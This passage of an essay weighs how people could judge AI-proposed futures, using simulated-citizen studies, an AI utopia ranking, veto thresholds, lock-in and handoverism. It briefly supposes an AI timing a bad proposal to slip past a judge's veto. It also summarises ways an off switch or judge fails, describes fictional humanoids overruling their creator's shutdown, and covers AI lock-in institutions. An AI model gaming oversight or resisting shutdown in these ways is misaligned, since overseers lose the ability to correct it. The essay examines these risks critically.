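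The Habermas Machine was trained to maximize the group's approval ratings. That is a sensible goal for a mediator, but it makes approval poor evidence that a statement is wise. The same is true of any future selected to please people. A vague statement could also win approval by leaving out what people disagree about. A group might endorse "people should be safe and free" without deciding whether Underhill may keep his hammer.

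### When AI models play the citizens

Both projects relied on people to reflect. CEV would instead have an AI predict the result of that reflection, and Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested how well current models do this. They first had GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, play 640 fictional Koreans and asked each one eight policy questions from national surveys. On average, the share of simulated Koreans choosing a given answer differed by 31 percentage points from the share of real Koreans who chose it.

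The model also failed to predict which demographic groups would be more supportive. In 110 comparisons between groups, it got the direction right in 49 and wrong in 51, with ten ties. Adding a life story to each identity didn't help. When the model answered the original questionnaire, two identities of the same sex, age, education and region gave the same pair of answers almost half the time, compared with only 4% to 8% of the time for two real people matched in the same way. The simulation therefore loses people who disagree with others like themselves, so a simulated America of 1800 might be missing the abolitionists.

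Jang and colleagues then compared six models with a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which a panel of South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each model, the researchers created 498 simulated citizens from the recorded age, sex, province, occupation and party of people who had answered the first survey. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides and debated in groups of six. In a control condition, each one saw only its own earlier statements.

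| Share in favor of resuming, among those who chose a side | Before any information | After reading | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| Six AI models, with debate | 28.7% to 89.0% | 34.0% to 63.3% | 30.6% to 49.1% |
| Six AI models, without hearing the others | same | same | 27.9% to 48.6% |

The real panel wanted to resume construction, but in all six models a majority of the simulated citizens wanted to stop. Debate made surprisingly little difference to their final positions. Most still disagreed with the real panel, even though the models had information about what it had recommended.

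In the experiments with fictional identities, groups ended in nearly the same place on six of seven questions, whether everyone began on one side, everyone began on the other, or the group was evenly split. This makes agreement hard to interpret when a judge asks an AI to model reflection from many starting points. The results may agree because people really would agree, or because the same model is playing all of them.

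The simulated citizens were also very sensitive to wording. A one-line reminder of their starting position made them much less likely to change sides. Jang and colleagues also gave them an argument against their current view and varied only the label saying who had made it. When the label said it was their own earlier statement, 81% to 93% switched. In every model, fewer switched when the label named another participant than when it named nobody. An AI company or government could probably get the verdict it wanted from simulated humanity by changing a few labels.

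The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models. Real participants had three days with experts and moderators, while the simulated ones had three rounds of debate. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning and gave them only five facts about each person. Better simulations may do better, but a lively and respectful debate isn't evidence of that, because groups in which nobody changed their mind scored at least as well on most measures of discussion quality as groups in which people did.

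An AI could also do the moral reasoning itself, adjusting principles and judgments until they fit together, as in reflective equilibrium. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models on moral dilemmas and found that some gave sophisticated justifications for choices that reflected much cruder reasoning. All 13 were also far more uniform across dilemmas than people are. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' principles don't match their concrete judgments, and that their justifications change depending on who appears to be asking. A model like this could revise its stated principles until they looked coherent without changing what it would do.

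AI does better when it talks to real people than when it replaces them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans. Most discussed a policy topic with one of six AI models for about ten minutes, and the rest talked to an AI about travel. The researchers used 65 proposals from earlier deliberative polls so they could compare the changes in opinion. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain support in the AI policy conversations too, while the conversations about travel had no such effect.

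The resemblance was only partial. Deliberative polls had brought Republicans and Democrats closer by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the AI conversations left the gap about the same. Hewitt and colleagues warn against training AI to match the polls, and say that similar changes in opinion can come from very different processes. If an AI moved people in the same direction as deliberation would, the judge would want to know whether it had given them good reasons or had simply been persuasive.

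### An AI that ranks utopias

UtopiaBench, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, ranks written descriptions of the future by how good, specific and plausible they are. It relies largely on Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that automatically scores new entries on each quality, though human visitors can also vote. UtopiaBench's creator hopes that a shared vision of a good future will make that future easier to reach.

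The scores use the Elo system from chess, in which an entry gains points by winning comparisons with other entries. If one entry is *d* points ahead of another, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), so a 100-point lead gives it about a 64% chance. A high goodness score means that the voters, mostly an AI at first, tend to prefer that future to the others on the list. It could still be a bad future if the others are worse or if the voters share a mistake.

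When the creator announced the project, "Machines of Loving Grace" was in first place, but the creator said it wasn't a great vision of utopia. The essay is by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which also made the AI judge. This is a conflict of interest, though it doesn't show that the judge was biased. One commenter said that the essay cheerfully describes a world in which the hard problems are already solved. Another thought it made separate claims about different parts of life and never described a coherent future.

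An AI judge could still be useful for comparing thousands of descriptions and flagging one that never explains who holds power. One commenter suggested having it rate each society from several perspectives, or as someone who doesn't know which inhabitant they will be. If it rated the humanoids' world this way, it might notice Sledge, whom a cheerful description would leave out.

But it can't certify that a future is good. Another commenter argued that if technology can rewrite what people enjoy, the best future is one where everyone sits in permanent bliss, and that varied and detailed utopias are a mistake. An AI that ranked such a world first or last would be taking a side in a dispute about values, and its score wouldn't give the other side a reason to change their minds. The creator accepted that the AI's votes might be little more than noise, and wanted to give them less weight after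 more than a few people had voted.

### What would have to be measured

An AI's forecast of human reflection should at least be more accurate than assuming that nobody will change their mind before a judge relies on it. In the Korean poll, that assumption would have been off from the final result by 2.2 percentage points, while the simulated debates were off by 10 to 29 points.

The accuracy of the forecast matters a lot. Suppose a future horrifies the judge, who thinks there is a 30% chance that it is bad. Suppose idealized reflection would remove the horror at 80% of good futures like this one and 20% of bad ones. The AI forecasts that the horror would fade.

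| How often the AI's forecasts are right | Chance that the future is bad |
|---|---|
| Always | 10% |
| 90% | 13% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 50% | 30% |

An AI that is right 60% of the time barely changes the judge's mind, and one that does no better than chance gives the judge no information. We don't know where current models would fall in this table, because nobody has tested how well they judge whether horror at an unfamiliar society is warranted.

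Researchers could start by training an AI only on texts written before 1958, when hardly any Americans approved of interracial marriage. They could ask it which of the period's aversions would fade if people knew more and thought longer, then compare its answers with what happened. They would need to include aversions that lasted, or an AI could score well by predicting that every aversion would fade. The test is also limited because it treats the opinions people came to hold as the ones ideal reflection would produce.

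Researchers could also run deliberative polls on strange futures, describing the hidden-textbook world to a few hundred people from different cultures, letting them question its defenders and critics over several weekends, and surveying them again after a year. An AI would predict beforehand how each person's view would change, including people who disagree with others of similar background. If its predictions stayed accurate when researchers changed the wording or used a different model, the judge would have some reason to trust it about the textbooks. Trusting it about galaxy Joe's mirrors would take much more evidence, because no panel today could understand the arguments well enough to check the forecast.

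## Deciding while doubt remains

After all these tests, a judge may still think there is a one-in-four chance that the hidden-textbook world is a mistake. Whether that is too much doubt depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

Let *p* be the probability that the future is bad. Refusing a good future costs *G*, and approving a bad one costs *L*. Approval then has an expected cost of *pL*, and refusal has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*G*. The judge should refuse if approval would cost more:

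*pL* > (1 − *p*)*G*, which is the same as *p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If accepting a misjudged utopia is nine times as bad as rejecting a good future, the judge should refuse any future that has more than a 10% chance of being a misjudged utopia. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Two judges who agree that the chance is 25% can therefore vote differently because they disagree about how much worse one error is than the other.

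### What happens after a refusal

Both losses depend on what people would get instead. Suppose a good future is worth 10 more than life now, and a bad one 90 less.

| After a refusal | Value of what follows | *G* | *L* | Refuse if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life goes on as now | 0 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| The AI soon proposes something nearly as good | 9 | 1 | 99 | 1% |
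| A less careful rival launches its own AI | −40 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Yudkowsky would tolerate about three tries, so refusing the first gives up less than refusing the third, and the judge should be strictest at the start. An AI that wanted a bad future approved would therefore save it for the last try. The judge should also be wary if the people who want a "yes" are the same ones who warn about the rival.

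Even a bad future may be better than what would follow a refusal. In that case *L* is negative, and the judge should approve no matter how doubtful they are. If everyone would otherwise die, many people would choose the humanoids. But if life would otherwise go on, a judge who is 95% sure that the humanoids are a mistake should approve them only if *G* is more than 19 times *L*.

### Whether people could go back

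A mistake does less harm if people can undo it. For example, a bad future might do its inhabitants 10 units of harm if they can return to their old way of life and 90 if they can't.

| Chance that people can go back | *L* | Refuse if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 50% |
| 90% | 18 | 36% |
| 50% | 50 | 17% |
| 0% | 90 | 10% |

With these figures, a judge who sees a 25% chance of a mistake should approve only if people have at least a 75% chance of being able to go back. In the textbook world, that chance is much better if the AI locks the books in a vault than if it burns them, but somebody must have the authority to open the vault, and enough people must remember what is in it. The humanoids do far worse on this test, because they operate on Sledge when he tries to shut them down.

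A powerful AI could make going back impossible for a very long time. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) describes how AI that can do any task as well as a person could produce *lock-in*, a state of affairs that nobody can change once it is in place. Human institutions drift because rulers die and their successors want different things. An institution run by AI could store its values digitally, correct copying errors, and keep spare copies in many places. It could also start a fresh copy of the original AI to rule on new kinds of cases. If it had overwhelming military and economic power as well, it could probably last for millions of years. The claim is that such an institution will be feasible, not that people will choose to build one, and it assumes that designers learn how to give an AI the values they intend.

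Such an institution could also protect its values by preventing any reasoning that might change them, even if that meant halting philosophy. People under it might never find out that their world was a misjudged utopia. But a judge shouldn't refuse everything permanent, because democracy and a ban on terrible weapons may also need protection from being overthrown. A lasting rule against forced brain surgery is much less worrying than one against discussing whether the textbooks should stay hidden.

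### A single veto

The main argument for letting people today veto a possible future is caution. Yudkowsky's rough safety rule is not to trust anything until you have seen it work better than you do, and programmers who never look at the outcome are taking a great deal on trust. Rejecting one plan also leaves many others open.

He argues the other side by imagining that al-Qaeda's programmers are about to build the first superintelligence. They are careful engineers who worry about their own moral mistakes. He would advise them to have the AI extrapolate everyone's wishes, which is what he would have it do himself. If they also needed a Last Judge, he would want them to have many safeguards, because the judge might discover that we all end up as atheists and be tempted to meddle.

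This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a veto based on their own deepest convictions, because al-Qaeda's judge would have deep convictions too. A judge could respond by using the veto only for complaints that people with very different values would share, such as the one about Sledge's operation.

A veto can also fail to stop a bad plan. In *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, Cederborg argues that having a judge doesn't make it less urgent to work out what goal an AI should have. The judge in this argument is an idealized version of a person, which the AI works out and then gives control of an off switch. Cederborg describes several ways this could go wrong:

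- The switch doesn't work, and the programmers launched the AI only because they trusted it.
- Reckless people remove the judge because they are certain that their goal is the right one.
- Sensible people disable the judge after repeated refusals. They suspect a fault, and they fear that a rival will launch something worse.
- The switch works, but the idealized judge approves a terrible plan.

Cederborg illustrates the last possibility with a man called Steve. The programmers misunderstand what a human mind is, so when they try to idealize Steve, they idealize something else. The resulting mind knows that it didn't come from a human and feels deeply uncomfortable about overruling humans, so it approves the plan even though it sees what is wrong with it. Steve doesn't object either, because he never understood the problem.

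The programmers might require the idealized judge to approve of the method that produced it. Cederborg thinks this could make matters worse, because the requirement favors minds that approve of any method that produces them and can exclude minds that notice a flaw in the method. If the AI's goal has the same flaw, the programmers will have excluded the judges who could have warned them about it.

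A living judge avoids these problems with idealization, but programmers can still remove or ignore the judge. Having a judge may also lead them to take more risks. Suppose that without a judge, they would launch only a plan with a 10% chance of being bad, but with a judge who catches 80% of bad plans, they would try one with a 60% chance. The risk of a bad future is then 12%, slightly higher than without the judge. Cederborg accepts that a sensible designer may be better off with a judge. In this example, the judge would have cut the risk to 2% if the programmers had kept to the original plan.

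A veto is probably enough to stop the humanoids if the judge sees Sledge's operation and not just the booklet. It works poorly for the textbooks because the judge has to answer before anyone has lived without them, and nobody can use the veto later if secrecy turns out badly.

### Small steps

People could instead try the future a little at a time. Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, calls a future of small improvements "protopia". In *Protopia* (2026), he argues that a world without problems would stagnate, because new problems drive progress. He also thinks that "one person's utopia will become another person's prison", because people keep changing their minds about what matters most.

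Small steps limit what people can lose, and they produce evidence. A hundred schools could volunteer for a trial in which fifty of them, chosen at random, lock away their physics textbooks for five years. If students at those fifty ended up knowing less physics than students at the others, Yudkowsky's prediction about secrecy would look doubtful, and the schools could unlock the books. The trial wouldn't show what happens when working scientists can't compare notes, but it would replace some of the judge's guesses with facts, and most families might accept the risk.

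Each step can change the standard by which people judge the next one. Suppose people accept any change that leaves them with at least 90% of the liberty they are used to. After seven such changes they could have as little as 48% of their original liberty, and after twenty as little as 12%, though they would have refused to give up that much at once. Underhill's neighbors could have lost their liberty this way, by letting the humanoids cook, then drive, then decide who may own a hammer.

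People could prevent this by comparing every step with the starting point, but an American community that judged every change by the standards of 1958 would have kept rejecting interracial marriage. It may be better to treat a large distance from the starting point as a reason for a fuller review. Every few steps, somebody would have to justify the whole change to people who had not yet lived with it.

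Small steps may also be too slow. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill sees much merit in protopia, but he expects superintelligence to bring many huge problems at once. People will have to decide whether to speed AI up, which could cure diseases sooner, or slow it down, which could give them time to become wiser and more secure. Solving the most urgent problem first doesn't settle that choice, and it might encourage people to take quick gains that make the distant future worse.

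### Communities that people can leave

Different groups could also try different futures at the same time. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick imagined a similar arrangement of many communities, each with its own idea of the good life, which people could join or leave. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Charbel Raphael also recommends a mixture of local experiments, along with money for urgent problems and a shared commitment to keeping power spread out and changes reversible.

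If people can leave, a mistake in one community does less damage, and they can compare one way of life with another. But a right to leave does little for someone who has nowhere to go or has never heard of anywhere else. An aggressive community might also absorb its neighbors, or every community might close its borders, trapping people where they were born.

Somebody also has to write the rules between communities, such as how much a child must learn about life elsewhere, and a plan for many communities needs a way to revise those rules. Yudkowsky raises this problem when he explains why an AI shouldn't begin by giving every individual their own wish. The programmers would have to decide how individuals may affect one another, and nobody could correct those rules later. He calls this a one-way hatch, because people acting together could choose a more individual system, but separate individuals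 couldn't go back.

The hidden textbooks fit this arrangement fairly well. Someone who grows up with secrecy can move to a town with a library and read everything, but someone who moves the other way gains less because they already know why the stars shine. Secrecy can therefore leave people with more options than openness does, provided they know the library exists and can reach it before they need a cure.

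The humanoids would be hard to confine to one community, because they exist to guard people from harm and a hammer in the next town is just as dangerous as one in Underhill's. Other communities would be safe only if someone could make the humanoids respect a border, and even Sledge, who created them, couldn't control them.

### Putting off the choice

People might also put off choosing a final future until they understand the choice better. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have promoted a *long reflection*, a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and debates what the best society would be. People would do the reflecting themselves, rather than have an AI predict where it would lead, as in CEV.

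The economist Robin Hanson called the long reflection crazy and bad in a 2021 blog post. He objected that stopping everyone from making big irreversible changes would take something like a world government, which might never allow the reflection to end. The long reflection could then become the kind of lock-in it was supposed to prevent. People also learn by trying things, so a society that bans risky experiments while it debates may lack the experience it needs to finish the debate.

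MacAskill's more general proposal is *viatopia*, an intermediate society on track for a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. A long reflection is one form it could take. He compares such a society to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that an education will help, and to lost travelers who climb to higher ground to see where they are.

His provisional list of what such a society needs begins with things useful for almost any goal, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that, to guide their society's course, people should keep many futures possible, be able and willing to reflect on their values, and debate in a way that lets better arguments win over time.

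The humanoids could do very well on the useful goods, since they would provide plenty for everyone, prevent wars, and eliminate most dangers. They fail because the people under their care can't change their society's direction. The hidden-textbook world has almost the opposite problem. Its people may be free to debate how to live, but their scientific knowledge, which is on MacAskill's list, is scattered among secret groups. That world might pass if the vault kept everything its people discovered and they could vote to open it.

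MacAskill also wants viatopia to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn its institutions. This is hard to combine with keeping options open, because the institutions may turn out to be a mistake that people need to undo. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests making any new form of global government explicitly temporary, and delaying decisions about who controls space. An expiry date helps only if the government can't extend it, so the judge should ask who would make the government step down.

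Delay can also do harm. About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. If a good future would prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean that about 0.75% of the people now alive die. If we count only people now alive and treat every death as equally bad, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. A year might easily be enough to do that if it is spent on careful testing rather than inconclusive debate.

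Delay also requires that nobody goes ahead alone. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that, except for not building superintelligent AI at all, every alternative he has heard to letting AI take charge is either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, a society that wants more time to decide whether to let AI take charge may have to postpone building superintelligent AI.

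MacAskill is wary of utopias because each generation has been confident about the perfect society and wrong in ways that its descendants found obvious. He expects our descendants to find any utopia we design now abhorrent. Yudkowsky makes the reverse claim, that their good world would horrify us. If both are right, neither we nor our descendants should expect to feel at home in the other's ideal society, which is a good reason not to make ours permanent.

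The philosopher Stephen Cave, who works on the future of AI at Cambridge, still wants people to imagine utopias. In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), he argues that avoiding apocalypse isn't enough and that people must decide which transformations they want from AI. After considering the turmoil of the 20th century, he recommends a pragmatic utopianism of humility and hope, in which AI helps establish the conditions for human flourishing. This may be close to viatopia in practice, since both involve providing good conditions rather than a finished blueprint. Cave's emphasis on hope is a useful corrective for a judge who finds it safest to refuse everything. Someone who followed his advice could welcome a town devoted to scientific discovery without wanting to take away everyone else's textbooks, and could use a robot for dangerous work without letting it forbid people from doing other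 work.

### A good future that belongs to someone else

Even someone who was certain that a future was good might not want it. People alive today might prefer to keep running their own lives, and it isn't obvious that they have a duty to bring about a better future.

A person can reasonably refuse the plan for themselves. Underhill may keep his hammer even if he would live longer without it. But a Last Judge refuses for everyone, including sick people who would welcome the humanoids' care. On the total view, it also matters that some happy people would be born only if the plan went ahead.

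Yudkowsky values the trillions of people who may live later, but thinks that at least some of the key decisions rightfully belong to people alive now. Future generations may rethink those decisions, and he wants present people to create and become the minds that do so. This view gives us a reason to refuse a future that replaces us with better judges, but not a right to stop our descendants from changing their minds.

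Others would hand the decisions to an AI. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) is repelled by the blogger Scott Alexander's suggestion that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, we should just ask it to "arrange the universe as you see fit." In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Teslo describes a developer at a large AI company who expects an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He doesn't want this, but he sees no other option and thinks it better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even optimistic visions of the future leave little room for people to govern themselves.

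Alexander's suggestion assumes that the AI is wise and benevolent, which is what a Last Judge is trying to find out. A benevolent AI might also give the decisions back, knowing how much people value making them. That wouldn't satisfy everyone. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kindly master is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. By that argument, Underhill would still not be free if the humanoids let him return to his hobby but could take away his hammer whenever they liked.

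The people Dan Hendrycks has in mind are willing to risk even more. Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. The threshold formula shows when a utilitarian would take that gamble. Suppose a good future is worth *V* and extinction is worth nothing. If people refuse now, they still have a chance *q* of reaching an equally good future later, so refusing is worth *qV*. Then *G* = (1 − *q*)*V* and *L* = *qV*, and the threshold is

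(1 − *q*)*V* / *V* = 1 − *q*.

The size of the prize doesn't affect whether a utilitarian should take the gamble, because it cancels out of the comparison with waiting. A utilitarian who thinks humanity has a 90% chance of getting there later should refuse a risk of extinction above 10%, while one who puts that chance at only 20% would accept a risk of up to 80%. So pessimism about waiting makes the gamble attractive. Bostrom made a related point in 2003, calculating that for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Hendrycks's warning applies best to people who have persuaded themselves that this is humanity's only chance, or who don't count human extinction as much of a loss if AIs survive.

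In November 2026, the dispute reached the heads of the AI companies. Mowshowitz quotes an Axios report that many people at Anthropic think humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and that executives elsewhere were pushing back. Amodei denied that he or Anthropic supports handing over control. Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, but Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, did not.

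A judge can refuse the humanoids without settling that dispute, because they would permanently end self-government for everyone, including people who would later want it back. Refusing the textbook world on everyone's behalf is harder to justify if it would hide only its own books and let its people leave. The chemist who spent her career writing textbooks can decline to move there, but she has a much weaker claim to stop others from founding it.
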